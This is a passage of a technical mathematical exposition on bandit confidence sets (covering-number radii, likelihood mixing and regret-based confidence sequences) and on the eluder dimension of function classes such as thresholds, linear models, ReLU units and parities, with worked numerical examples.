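If the reward functions are linear, $\langle\theta,\phi(a)\rangle$ with $d = 10$ features, and θ and every feature vector have length at most 1, then parameter vectors within α of each other give predictions within α of each other. It is therefore enough to cover the unit ball of $\mathbb R^{10}$ with balls of radius α. We can do this by choosing centres in the unit ball more than α apart until no more fit, since every point of the unit ball is then within α of a centre. The balls of radius $\alpha/2$ around these centres do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius $1+\alpha/2$, so comparing volumes shows that there are at most $(1+2/\alpha)^{10}$ centres.

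Let σ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and $t = 10{,}000$, so that $\alpha = 10^{-8}$. Predictions lie between −1 and 1, so $C = 2$ after a shift. Then

$$\beta \approx 2\left(10\log(1+2\times10^8) + \log 20\right) + 0.005 \approx 2\,(191.1 + 3.0) \approx 388 .$$

The replacement error of 0.005 is negligible, which suggests that the cover is finer than it needs to be. Minimising the formula over α at this $t$ gives α ≈ 0.00004 and β ≈ 241.

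The ellipsoid for linear bandits is far smaller. Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, give a version that, in the notation used here, contains the true parameter in all rounds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$(\theta-\hat\theta_t)^\top V_t\,(\theta-\hat\theta_t) \le \sigma^2\left(2\log\frac1\delta + \log\frac{\det V_t}{\lambda^d}\right) + \lambda\|\theta^*\|^2 .$$

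The determinant is largest when the learner spreads its plays evenly over the ten directions. With λ = 1 the logarithm is then $10\log 1001 \approx 69.1$, and the right-hand side is $0.25\,(6.0+69.1)+1 \approx 19.8$. The bound for the 2011 ellipsoid of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues has an extra cross term and is about 28.4 for the same numbers.

The ellipsoid's distance adds $\lambda\|\theta-\hat\theta_t\|^2$ to the empirical squared distance, and its centre is the regularised estimate. The added term is never negative, so every function in the ellipsoid is also within 19.8 of the centre in empirical squared distance. The covering-number formula gives a radius about twenty times larger, but it doesn't require linearity.

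### Kolmogorov dimension and richer classes

For many classes $N(\alpha)$ grows roughly like $(1/\alpha)^k$ for some exponent $k$. The Kolmogorov dimension is this exponent:

$$\dim_K(\mathcal F) = \limsup_{\alpha\to0}\frac{\log N(\alpha)}{\log(1/\alpha)} .$$

It is 0 for a finite class and at most $d$ for a linear class with $d$ features. With α and δ both set to $1/t^2$, the radius is

$$\beta_t = 16\sigma^2\left(1 + \dim_K(\mathcal F) + o(1)\right)\log t ,$$

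where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that goes to zero as $t$ grows. (The proposition as printed omits the σ² that appears in its proof.) The radius therefore grows only logarithmically with time for any class of finite Kolmogorov dimension.

Generalised linear models, in which the reward is an increasing function $g$ of $\langle\theta,\phi(a)\rangle$, also have dimension at most $d$ if the slope of $g$ is bounded. A flat stretch of $g$ makes learning harder but does not enlarge β, because one function in the cover can represent all the parameters that give nearly the same predictions.

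Some natural classes have infinite Kolmogorov dimension. Consider the functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1 in size. Such a function can turn up or down in each of about $1/\alpha$ short steps, so the number of noticeably different functions is exponential in $1/\alpha$, and $\log N(\alpha)$ is of order $1/\alpha$. More generally, suppose that $\log N(\alpha)$ is of order $\alpha^{-p}$. The choice $\alpha = 1/t^2$ would make the first term of order $t^{2p}$, which for $p \ge 1/2$ is at least $t$ and so useless. The two terms balance when $\alpha^{-p}$ is of the same order as $\alpha t$, which gives

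$$\alpha \sim t^{-1/(p+1)}, \qquad \beta_t \sim t^{\,p/(p+1)} .$$

For the functions of bounded slope, $p = 1$ and $\beta_t$ grows like $\sqrt t$. This is slower than $t$, so the set still shrinks at points that the learner keeps visiting. After $t$ plays of one action, the largest error there is about $\sqrt{\beta_t/t}$, or $t^{-1/4}$. Halving it takes sixteen times as many plays, compared with four times as many for a finite class. Some of this slowness comes from the proof, because the second term of the radius is calculated as if the replacement errors in all rounds had their largest size and the same sign.

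### When the class misses the truth

Suppose now that $f^*$ is not in the class, but that some $g\in\mathcal F$ is within ε of it at every point. The confidence set cannot contain $f^*$, so the aim is to keep $g$. The fit has no more loss than $g$, and expanding the squares around $g$ gives

$$0 \ge L_t(\hat f_t) - L_t(g) = D_t(\hat f_t,g) + 2\sum_{s<t}(\hat f_t-g)(a_s)\,(g-f^*)(a_s) - 2\sum_{s<t}(\hat f_t-g)(a_s)\,\eta_s .$$

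By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the middle sum is at least $-2\varepsilon\sqrt{t\,D_t(\hat f_t,g)}$. The supermartingale bound, with $g$ in the place of $f^*$, limits the noise term to $\frac12D_t(\hat f_t,g) + 4\sigma^2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$. Writing β for the usual finite-class radius and solving for the distance,

$$\sqrt{D_t(\hat f_t,g)} \le 2\varepsilon\sqrt t + \sqrt{4\varepsilon^2t+\beta} .$$

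When ε = 0, this is the earlier radius. For large $t$, the squared radius grows like $16\varepsilon^2t$. With 1,024 functions, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 as before, β ≈ 19.9. If ε = 0.05, the squared radius has to be about 439 after 10,000 rounds. At an action that the learner played every round, the set then allows errors of about 0.21, compared with 0.045 when ε = 0, and more data cannot bring this below 4ε = 0.2. The learner also has to know ε, or an upper bound on it, to choose the radius.

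Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. An example is a contextual bandit with two contexts and a class of two functions, $f$ and $g$. The first context has one action, with mean reward 0.5; $f$ predicts 0.5 and $g$ predicts 0.55. The second context has a safe action with mean reward 0.5, which both functions predict correctly, and a better action with mean reward 1, for which $f$ predicts 0 and $g$ predicts 1. The error of $g$ is never more than 0.05, while $f$ is off by 1 on the better action.

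If the first context keeps coming up, $f$ fits the data better, and the squared distance between the two functions grows by 0.0025 a round. The fixed radius for two functions is $2\log(2/0.05) \approx 7.4$, so after about 3,000 rounds the set no longer contains $g$. When the second context appears, the learner takes the safe action and loses 0.5. The safe action gives the learner no evidence of its mistake, so it loses another 0.5 every time the context returns. To prevent this, $\beta$ has to grow at least in proportion to $\varepsilon^2t$.

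### How loose proved radii are in a simulation

Even when the function class contains the true function, a confidence radius with a proven guarantee can be much larger than the one that works best. Russo and Van Roy simulated a linear bandit with ten features, 100 actions and standard Gaussian noise. They drew the ten coefficients from a Gaussian with variance 10 and the features uniformly at random, and averaged regret over 1,000 periods and 5,000 trials.

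| Algorithm | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Optimism with the 2011 ellipsoid | 339.7 |
| Optimism with a proved radius for Gaussian rewards | 198.7 |
| Posterior sampling | 97.5 |
| Optimism with a tuned radius | 68.9 |

The setup of the comparison favoured the proved radii. Russo and Van Roy set δ to 1 in both formulas to shrink the sets, which gives up the guarantee. They also searched for the best regulariser for the 2011 ellipsoid and gave the algorithm that uses it the true length of the parameter vector.

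The second and fourth rows are the most informative pair because both algorithms add a multiple of the posterior standard deviation to the posterior mean and differ only in the multiple. Changing the multiple cut regret by about two thirds, so the size of the set, rather than its shape, accounts for the loss here. The 68.9 is a best case, since Russo and Van Roy chose the multiple to minimise average regret on this problem over a known number of periods.

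One reason for the gap is that the three-line argument for optimism only requires the upper bound to be high enough at the best action, whereas the ellipsoid has to hold in all ten directions at once. For a Gaussian, a 95% upper limit in one direction is 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, but a ball that contains a ten-dimensional Gaussian 95% of the time has a radius of 4.3 standard deviations.

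### Averaging over the class instead of counting it

Recent work has made the sets smaller while keeping the guarantee. The union bound is one reason they were larger than necessary. In the supermartingale argument, it uses a separate gambler for each candidate function, each starting with one coin, and requires all of them to stay below $|\mathcal F|/\delta$ coins. A single gambler can instead divide one coin among the candidates before the first round. The total still starts at 1 and cannot grow on average, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ it stays below $1/\delta$ in every round.

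This is the idea behind likelihood mixing, the method of Kirschner and colleagues. They use the value $\lambda = 1/(2\sigma^2)$, at which the wealth staked on a function $g$ is $e^{(L_t(f^*)-L_t(g))/(2\sigma^2)}$. If μ is the distribution that divides the coin, the resulting set keeps every $f\in\mathcal F$ with

$$L_t(f) \le 2\sigma^2\log\frac1\delta - 2\sigma^2\log\,\mathbb E_{g\sim\mu}\left[e^{-L_t(g)/(2\sigma^2)}\right].$$

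For a finite class and a uniform μ, the average is at least $e^{-L_t(\hat f_t)/(2\sigma^2)}/|\mathcal F|$, because the best fit contributes that much. So every function in the set has a loss at most $2\sigma^2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$ above that of the best fit. This margin is half that of the loss-level set in the previous section. For 1,024 functions, it is 5.0 instead of 9.9.

The margin falls further when many functions fit well. If 64 of the 1,024 functions fit as well as the best one, the margin drops to $2\sigma^2\log(16/\delta) \approx 2.9$, as if the class had only 16 members. Functions that the data do not distinguish no longer count separately, and the method does not need a cover or a choice of α, even for an infinite class.

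The same effect explains most of the difference between 388 and 19.8 in the linear example. After $t$ rounds spread over all directions, the data determine each of the $d$ coefficients to within roughly $1/\sqrt t$, so the parameters that fit almost as well as the best one have a share of μ of order $t^{-d/2}$. The negative logarithm of this share is about $\frac d2\log t$. A cover with $\alpha = 1/t^2$ separates functions that the data cannot distinguish, and the logarithm of its size is about $2d\log t$. The factor in front of the logarithm is also four times larger for the cover, $8\sigma^2$ instead of $2\sigma^2$.

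A regret proof needs bounds on the distances between functions, and a set defined by losses provides them only indirectly. In the linear model, the extra loss equals the squared distance, so the conversion doesn't weaken the bound. For a general finite class, the new margin and the class-wide inequality of the previous section together imply that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every $f$ in the set satisfies $D_t(f,f^*) \le 12\sigma^2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$. The earlier bound for the loss-level set had 16 in place of 12, so the new margin improves the distance bound only modestly unless many functions fit well.

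The guarantee holds for any distribution μ that the learner fixes before seeing data, even if μ would be inaccurate as a Bayesian prior. A poor choice makes the set larger, but the set still contains $f^*$ with the stated probability.

Computing the average over a large class can be intractable. Kirschner and colleagues show that the learner may replace μ in each round with any distribution that depends only on earlier data, such as one that puts all its weight on a single estimate or on a few samples from an approximate posterior. A bad approximation again makes the set larger, but the set remains valid.

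They also extend the method to some classes that do not contain the truth. If the candidate reward distributions form a convex set (every mixture of members is also a member), the confidence set keeps the member closest to the truth without any widening. However, the proof needs an inequality to hold at every visited point, so the same member must be closest to the truth at all of them. The two-context example fails this condition even after adding all mixtures of $f$ and $g$, because $f$ is exactly right in the first context and $g$ in the second.

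### A radius from a forecaster's losses

A second route to the same sets goes through a prediction game. In each round a forecaster sees the point $a_s$, announces a probability distribution $p_s$ for the reward, and then loses $-\log p_s(r_s)$, which is large if the reward was unlikely under the forecast. With Gaussian noise, a forecaster that always trusted the function $f$ would lose $(f(a_s)-r_s)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant. Write $\ell_s(f)$ for this loss. Then for any forecaster,

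$$\sum_{s<t}\left(\ell_s(f^*) - \ell_s(\hat f_t)\right) = \sum_{s<t}\left(-\log p_s(r_s) - \ell_s(\hat f_t)\right) + \sum_{s<t}\left(\ell_s(f^*) + \log p_s(r_s)\right).$$

The first sum on the right is the forecaster's excess loss over the best fit in hindsight. Papers call this the forecaster's regret, although it is unrelated to lost reward. The second sum is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. By the gambler argument, it stays below $\log(1/\delta)$ in all rounds with probability at least $1-\delta$, because no forecaster can systematically out-predict the true distribution. Adding $\log(1/\delta)$ to any upper bound on the excess loss therefore gives a valid margin.

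*Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (Clerico, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a general method. A confidence sequence is a series of sets, one per round, that all contain the true parameter simultaneously with the stated probability. The learner never has to run the forecaster, because the proof only requires that one with a small excess loss exists. The forecaster can be impossible to compute in practice, and it may even depend on the true parameter.

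This works well only if the forecaster predicts a distribution. If it predicts a single number and is scored by squared error, the best known guarantees give a margin of order $d(\log t)^2$ for linear models, compared with $d\log t$ when it predicts a distribution. A good distributional forecaster averages the predictions of all functions in the class, weighted by how well each has predicted so far. For a finite class, its excess loss is at most $\log|\mathcal F|$, which gives the same margin as before.

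Kirschner and colleagues prove nearly the same theorem. When the forecaster uses Bayes' rule, the two constructions are identical before any bound on the excess loss is substituted. In *The concentration game*, Balsubramani (2026) derives Bayesian updating and the excess loss of such forecasters from a single identity, but does not claim new rates.

### What adaptive data cost

For linear models, Clerico and colleagues report that their radius for adaptively chosen points matches a lower bound that Lattimore proved in 2023. The factor $\log t$ is therefore the price of letting past rewards influence which points come next. If the points do not depend on the rewards, a forecaster can use the whole list of points in advance, and the factor disappears. In the linear case with known noise level, Clerico and colleagues' bound becomes

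$$D_t(f_{\theta^*},\hat f_t) \le 2\sigma^2\left(d\log3 + 2\log\frac1\delta\right),$$

which is about 8.5 for the numbers used above, whatever the number of rounds. It holds at one sample size fixed beforehand, and not in all rounds at once. An optimistic learner cannot use it, because it chooses its actions by looking at past rewards.

The table compares the sets for the linear example with $t = 10{,}000$. The last column gives the largest difference from the fit that each set allows in any of ten perpendicular directions, assuming 1,000 plays in each direction with feature vectors of length 1.

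| Set | Squared radius | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cover with α = 1/t² | 388 | 0.62 |
| Cover with the best α | 241 | 0.49 |
| 2011 ellipsoid | 28.4 | 0.17 |
| Ellipsoid of Kirschner and colleagues | 19.8 | 0.14 |
| Points fixed in advance | 8.5 | 0.09 |

The lower bound is for the worst case, and a learner's own data may allow a smaller radius. The determinant in the ellipsoid's radius depends on the points visited, while the covering formula gives the same number for every sequence of points. If the learner in the example plays a single action of length 1 for all 10,000 rounds, $\log\det V_t$ is $\log 10{,}001 \approx 9.2$ instead of 69.1, and the squared radius falls from 19.8 to 4.8. The set then allows an error of up to 0.022 at that action, compared with about 0.010 for a standard 95% normal interval with the sample size fixed in advance.

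Results for generalised linear models were less settled when Clerico and colleagues wrote in 2025. When the points are chosen without regard to the rewards, their radius grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the steepest and flattest slopes of $g$. Their comparison with the best possible forecasters left a gap that depends on the flattest slope, and they called closing it the most exciting question for future research.

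## The eluder dimension and its value for common function classes

How tightly a confidence set constrains the function's value at the next point depends on the function class. If every candidate is a multiple of one known function, a few observations where that function is large determine the true function everywhere. In the earlier example of functions that are 1 at a single number, each miss rules out only the number tried. To measure this difference, Russo and Van Roy imagine an "eluder" who tries, for as long as possible, to choose points whose values the learner cannot determine from earlier observations.

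### Independence at a scale

Fix a number $\varepsilon > 0$. A point $x$ is ε-independent of the points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ if the class contains two functions $f$ and $f'$ with

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i)-f'(x_i)\right)^2} \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad |f(x)-f'(x)| > \varepsilon .$$

A point $x$ is ε-dependent on the earlier points if any two functions in the class whose empirical distance on those points is at most ε also differ by at most ε at $x$, and ε-independent otherwise. For linear functions with unrestricted coefficients, 0-independence is ordinary linear independence of the feature vectors.

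The definition applies the same ε to the difference between two functions at the new point and to their empirical distance, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences at the earlier points. Two functions that differ by 0.1 at every earlier point have an empirical distance of 0.5 after 25 points and 1 after 100. At ε = 0.5, this pair can make a new point independent of 25 earlier points, but not of 100.

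The eluder dimension $\dim_E(\mathcal F,\varepsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence of points such that, for a single $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$, every point is $\varepsilon'$-independent of those before it. A point is $\varepsilon'$-dependent on any sequence that contains it, so no point can appear twice, and the dimension is at most the number of points. With $A$ unrelated actions whose mean rewards can be anything between 0 and 1, the dimension equals $A$ for every $\varepsilon$ below 1.

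### Why larger scales count

A smaller ε can lengthen or shorten the sequence. It lets smaller disagreements count, but it also requires closer agreement on the earlier points.

Let $f_0,\dots,f_{10}$ be functions on ten points $x_1,\dots,x_{10}$. The function $f_0$ is 0 everywhere, and for $i \geq 1$, $f_i$ equals $i/100$ at every point except $x_i$, where it equals $1 + i/100$. At the scale 0.5, all ten points form an independent sequence, because $f_i$ exceeds $f_0$ by more than 1 at $x_i$ and their empirical distance on the other nine points is at most 0.3. At the scale 0.005, the longest independent sequence has length 1, because any two of the functions differ by at least 0.01 at every point, so no pair is within 0.005 on the first point, as the independence of a second point would require.

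A regret proof has to count disagreements of every size from about $1/T$ upwards. Because the definition allows any $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$, the dimension never increases with $\varepsilon$, so its value at $1/T$ is an upper bound on its value at every larger scale. For the eleven functions above, the dimension at scale 0.005 is 10.

### A pair of functions, or one function and the truth

Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, work with a variant that compares every function with the same $f^*$. It is the largest $m$ for which there are points $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and functions $f_1,\dots,f_m$ in the class with

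$$|f_i(x_i)-f^*(x_i)| > \varepsilon' \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j<i}\left(f_i(x_j)-f^*(x_j)\right)^2 \le \varepsilon'^2 \qquad\text{for every } i,$$

again for some $\varepsilon'\ge\varepsilon$. The dimension of the class is the maximum over all $f^*$ in it. This variant is enough for regret proofs that compare one member of the confidence set with the true function.

The variant is never larger than the original, since $f_i$ and $f^*$ are one possible pair, but it can be smaller. Here are three functions on three points, at the scale ε = 1:

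| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $g$ | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| $h$ | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The pairs $(f,g)$, $(f,h)$ and $(g,h)$ make $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ independent in turn, so the original definition gives 3. For $(g,h)$, the differences of 0.6 on the two earlier points give an empirical distance of only 0.85. The variant gives at most 2, because each point needs its own function other than $f^*$. In general the variant is at most $|\mathcal F|-1$, while the original can be as large as the number of pairs, $|\mathcal F|(|\mathcal F|-1)/2$.

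For the linear, generalised linear and parity classes below, the upper bounds hold for both versions.

### Single points and thresholds

On a domain of $n$ points, the class containing the zero function and the $n$ indicators, each equal to 1 at one point and 0 elsewhere, has eluder dimension $n$ at any scale below 1. At such a scale, two functions with values 0 and 1 are close on the earlier points only if they agree there exactly. With the zero function as $f^*$, the indicator of $x_i$ agrees with $f^*$ at every point but $x_i$, so the points form an independent sequence in any order. Without the zero function, the dimension is $n-1$, because after $n-1$ zeros the learner knows where the 1 is. Russo and Van Roy give $n$ for that case too. For the earlier example, with one indicator for every number between 0 and 1, the dimension is infinite.

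In supervised learning, where labelled examples arrive at random, the usual measure of a binary class is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points on which the class produces every pattern of 0s and 1s. The indicators have VC dimension 1, since none of them is 1 at two points. Learning to predict is correspondingly easy, because a learner that predicts 0 everywhere is wrong at no more than one of the $n$ points. But a bandit learner has to find the 1, and predicting the zeros correctly doesn't help it do that.

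Russo and Van Roy explain the gap by comparing two kinds of dependence. Under the VC dimension, one point depends on another if some value at the second could restrict the value at the first. This always holds for the indicators, since a 1 at one point rules out a 1 at any other. Under the eluder dimension, the first point depends on the second only if every possible value at the second determines the value at the first. The indicators don't meet this condition, because a 0 at the second point doesn't determine the value at the first.

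The threshold functions on the points $1,\dots,n$ also have VC dimension 1. Here $f_i(x)$ is 1 if $x \ge i$ and 0 otherwise, for $i = 1,\dots,n+1$, so $f_{n+1}$ is 0 everywhere. If the points arrive in increasing order and the truth is $f_{n+1}$, then $f_i$ agrees with the truth at $1,\dots,i-1$ and differs from it at $i$. The eluder dimension is again $n$.

This value depends on the order of the points. Without noise, a learner could find one of 1,025 thresholds on 1,024 points with about ten well-placed observations, by halving the remaining range each time. The star number does not depend on order. Its definition is the same as that of the variant with a fixed $f^*$, except that $f_i$ must be close to $f^*$ on all the other points of the sequence, not only the earlier ones. For the indicators it is $n$, as before. For thresholds it is 2, because the only functions that differ from a threshold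 $f_i$ at a single point are its neighbours $f_{i-1}$ and $f_{i+1}$. Choosing a subset of the points does not increase the star number because, as *Answer or Abstain* (2026) notes, the patterns on any subset form a path, so each has at most two neighbours.

### Linear functions

Let $f_\theta(x) = \langle\theta,\phi(x)\rangle$ with $d$ features, where θ has length at most $R$ and every feature vector has length at most 1. Only the product of the two lengths matters, since doubling the features and halving θ gives the same functions. (Li and colleagues point out that Russo and Van Roy's stated bound omits the length of the features.)

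Suppose that each of $x_1,\dots,x_m$ is ε-independent of those before it. Write $\phi_i$ for the features of $x_i$, and $w_i$ for the difference between the two parameter vectors that make $x_i$ independent. The length of $w_i$ is at most $2R$, and

$$\langle w_i,\phi_i\rangle^2 > \varepsilon^2, \qquad \sum_{j<i}\langle w_i,\phi_j\rangle^2 \le \varepsilon^2 .$$

The proof tracks the determinant of the matrix

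$$V_i = \lambda I + \sum_{j<i}\phi_j\phi_j^\top, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4R^2} .$$

With this λ, the quadratic form $w_i^\top V_i w_i$ is at most $\varepsilon^2 + \lambda\cdot 4R^2 = 2\varepsilon^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\varepsilon^2 < \langle w_i,\phi_i\rangle^2 \le \left(w_i^\top V_i w_i\right)\left(\phi_i^\top V_i^{-1}\phi_i\right) \le 2\varepsilon^2\,\phi_i^\top V_i^{-1}\phi_i ,$$

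so $\phi_i^\top V_i^{-1}\phi_i > 1/2$. Adding $\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ to $V_i$ multiplies its determinant by exactly $1+\phi_i^\top V_i^{-1}\phi_i$. Each independent point therefore increases the determinant by a factor of more than 3/2, and

$$\det V_{m+1} \ge \lambda^d\left(\tfrac32\right)^m .$$

The determinant cannot grow that fast for long. It is the product of the $d$ eigenvalues, whose sum is at most $\lambda d + m$, and a product with a given sum is largest when its factors are equal. Hence $\det V_{m+1}\le(\lambda+m/d)^d$. Combining the two bounds and taking the $d$-th root gives

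$$\left(\tfrac32\right)^{m/d} \le 1 + \frac{m}{d}\cdot\frac{4R^2}{\varepsilon^2} .$$

The left side grows exponentially in $m/d$ and the right side only linearly, so $m/d$ can be at most of order $\log(R/\varepsilon)$. Li and colleagues derive the explicit bound

$$\dim_E(\mathcal F,\varepsilon) \le \frac{3e}{e-1}\, d\,\log\frac{24R^2}{\varepsilon^2} .$$

With ten features, $R=1$ and ε = 0.0001, this is about 1,025. Solving the previous inequality numerically gives about 590.

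The logarithm in the bound is necessary. Li and colleagues include an example by Mahajan and Lovett that reaches the same order. With one feature and ε = 0.0001, the points are those where the feature equals 1/8192, 1/4096 and so on, doubling up to 1. The true function is zero, and each point's parameter makes the prediction there 0.00011. The same parameter predicts half of that at the previous point, a quarter at the one before, and so on, so the empirical distance over the earlier points is about 0.00006, which is below ε. Each of the 14 points is therefore independent of the earlier ones, even though the class has only one parameter. Repeating the construction for each of ten features gives 140 points, so the dimension in this example lies between 140 and 590.

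The same bound holds for any class that is linear in known features, including polynomials of bounded degree, whose features are the monomials. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) lists Osband and Van Roy's 2014 bound of order $p^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for quadratic functions of a $p$-dimensional vector.

### Generalised linear functions and the factor r²

Now let $f_\theta(x) = g(\langle\theta,\phi(x)\rangle)$ for an increasing function $g$ whose slope lies between μ and $L$, and write $r = L/\mu$. The determinant proof needs to pass from differences in $f$ to differences in the linear part, and it loses a factor each way:

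$$|\langle w_i,\phi_i\rangle| > \frac{\varepsilon}{L}, \qquad \sum_{j<i}\langle w_i,\phi_j\rangle^2 \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\mu^2} .$$

A large difference at the new point might come from a small change in the linear part where $g$ is steep, and close agreement on the earlier points might hide a large change where $g$ is flat. With $\lambda = \varepsilon^2/(4R^2\mu^2)$, the earlier calculation gives $\phi_i^\top V_i^{-1}\phi_i > 1/(2r^2)$. Each independent point may then raise the determinant by a factor of only $1+1/(2r^2)$, so the sequence can be roughly $r^2$ times as long:

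$$\dim_E(\mathcal F,\varepsilon) \le \frac{3e}{e-1}\, d\,r^2\log\frac{24R^2L^2}{\varepsilon^2} .$$

The factor can be large for ordinary models. The logistic function has slope 0.25 at 0 and about 0.0066 at ±5. If the linear part ranges from −5 to 5, then $r$ is about 38 and $r^2$ about 1,400. Li and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, it was open whether the bound needs this factor.

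When $r$ is moderate, the generalised linear bound is useful for classes that the linear bound does not cover. For example, the functions $e^{\theta x}$ with $\theta$ and $x$ between 0 and 1 have one parameter, and the exponential link has a slope between 1 and $e$, so $r^2$ is about 7.4. No finite set of features makes all of these functions linear.

### A single ReLU unit

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function $\max(z,0)$, a common building block of neural networks. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs, so $r$ is infinite and the bound above is vacuous. The eluder dimension really is large in this case. Let $x$ range over the unit ball in $\mathbb R^d$, and let

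$$f_{\theta,b}(x) = \max\left(\langle\theta,x\rangle+b,\,0\right), \qquad \|\theta\|^2+b^2\le R^2 .$$

Li and colleagues state a lower bound of $(R/4\varepsilon)^{d/2}$ for ε below $R/4$. They prove it by finding many points on the unit sphere such that, for each point, some function in the class is positive there and zero at all the others.

For a unit vector $u$, let

$$f_u(x) = \max\left(\frac{R}{\sqrt2}\left(\langle u,x\rangle - 1 + \frac{2\varepsilon}{R}\right),\,0\right).$$

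This function belongs to the class and equals $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon > \varepsilon$ at $u$. It is 0 at any unit vector $v$ with $\langle u,v\rangle\le 1-2\varepsilon/R$, or equivalently, at distance at least $\delta = 2\sqrt{\varepsilon/R}$ from $u$. Unit vectors that are pairwise at least δ apart therefore form an independent sequence, with the zero function as $f^*$.

To find a large set of this kind, keep adding points on the sphere, each at least δ from those already chosen, until no more fit. Every point of the sphere is then within δ of a chosen one, so the caps of radius δ around the chosen points cover the sphere. Each cap takes up at most a fraction $\delta^{d-1}/2$ of the surface, so there are at least

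$$\frac{2}{\delta^{d-1}} = 2\left(\frac{R}{4\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-1)/2}$$

points. The exponent is $(d-1)/2$ rather than the $d/2$ of the published statement, which relies on a packing bound for the solid ball. The surface of the ball has one dimension fewer.

Either way, the growth is exponential in $d$. With $d=10$, $R=1$ and ε = 0.01, the count is about 3.9 million. By the determinant inequality, linear functions with ten features have at most about 350 independent points at the same scale. The ReLU class has only eleven parameters, but each $f_u$ is zero outside a small cap, so these functions behave much like the indicators of single points. As with the indicators, the order of the points does not matter, and the star number is just as large.

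Enlarging a class cannot lower its eluder dimension, so the lower bound also holds for any network class that contains these single units. Giving the flat side of the ReLU a slope of 0.1, as in a "leaky" ReLU, restores the generalised linear bound with $r^2 = 100$. Algorithms that do not rely on the eluder dimension can learn some ReLU models with far less data, so a large eluder dimension does not prove that a class is hard to learn.

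### Parities

For parity functions, the eluder dimension is far smaller than any generalised linear representation would suggest. The points are strings of $D$ bits. Each of the $2^D$ functions corresponds to a subset of the positions and equals 1 if the string has an even number of ones in those positions and −1 otherwise.

The values are ±1, so two functions differ by 0 or 2 at each point. At any scale below 2, being close on the earlier points again means agreeing there exactly. Write the two subsets as bit vectors $a$ and $a'$, and let $c = a - a'$, with all arithmetic modulo 2. The two parities agree at a string $b$ exactly when $\langle c,b\rangle = 0$. If they agree at $b_1,\dots,b_{i-1}$, they also agree at every sum of those strings. So if they disagree at $b_i$, then $b_i$ is not such a sum, which makes it linearly independent of the earlier strings. At most $D$ strings can be linearly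 independent, so the eluder dimension is at most $D$.

Writing the parities as $g(\langle w,\phi(x)\rangle)$ with an increasing $g$ requires at least $2^{D/2}-1$ features. Since the parities take only the values ±1, there is a threshold $t$ such that each parity is the sign of $\langle w,\phi(x)\rangle - t$. Treating the threshold as one more feature expresses the parities as signs of inner products. The smallest dimension in which a class can be written this way is its sign-rank, and Forster proved in 2002 that the sign-rank of the parities is at least $2^{D/2}$. For 20 bits, a generalised linear representation therefore needs at least 1,023 features, while the eluder dimension is at most 20.

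Li and colleagues asked whether every class with a small eluder dimension can be written as a generalised linear model. The parities are a counterexample. They also made the stronger conjecture that sign-rank can grow without limit while the eluder dimension stays constant, which Li (2025) repeated in a doctoral thesis, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. *Sign-Rank, Index, and List Replicability* (Blondal, Hatami and colleagues, 2026) disproved this conjecture by showing that a binary class with star number at most $s$ has sign-rank at most $2^{2^{O(s\log s)}}$. The star number never exceeds the eluder dimension, so a constant eluder dimension implies a bounded sign-rank.

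Their proof uses a graph with the functions on one side and the points on the other, where a function is joined to each point at which its value is −1. If the star number is small, certain large patterns cannot occur in this graph, and by a theorem of Atminas it can then be divided into a limited number of blocks. Within each block the functions behave like thresholds on a line, which have sign-rank at most 2, and the sign-rank of the whole class is at most the sum over the blocks. The resulting bound is doubly exponential, so it does not rule out gaps as large as that of the parities, or larger.

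Conversely, sign-rank does not bound the star number or the eluder dimension. Half-planes, which are 1 on one side of a line and −1 on the other, have sign-rank at most 3. But given any finite set of points on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest, so the star number and the eluder dimension are both infinite.

### What makes the dimension of a binary class large

For a class whose functions take only two values, the eluder dimension at small scales does not depend on ε. It is at least $\log_2|\mathcal F|$, a bound that Li credits to Hanneke. To prove it, pick a point where the remaining functions disagree, keep the larger of the two groups, and repeat until one function is left. Each step removes at most half of the functions, so this takes at least $\log_2|\mathcal F|$ steps. Let $f^*$ be the last function. Each chosen point is independent of the earlier ones because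 the functions discarded there agree with $f^*$ at all earlier points but not at this one.

Together with the upper bound $|\mathcal F|-1$, this means that a binary class has a finite eluder dimension exactly when the class is finite. The parities are at the lower end of the range, and the indicators and thresholds are at the upper end. The lower bound also implies that $\log|\mathcal F|$, which sets the squared radius of the confidence set, is at most 0.7 times the eluder dimension.

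The star number and the threshold dimension give more information about where a class falls in that range. The threshold dimension is the largest $m$ for which there are points $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and functions $f_1,\dots,f_m$ such that $f_i$ agrees with $f^*$ at every point before $x_i$ and disagrees with it at $x_i$ and every later point. The star number also governs how many labels a learner needs when it can choose which examples get labelled. The threshold dimension is also finite exactly when a learner can predict labels one at a time with a bounded number of mistakes.

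Li and colleagues proved that, for any binary class and any $f^*$ in it,

$$\max\{\text{star},\text{threshold}\} \le \text{eluder} \le 4^{\max\{\text{star},\text{threshold}\}} ,$$

where all three quantities are relative to the same $f^*$. The eluder dimension is therefore finite exactly when the other two are both finite.

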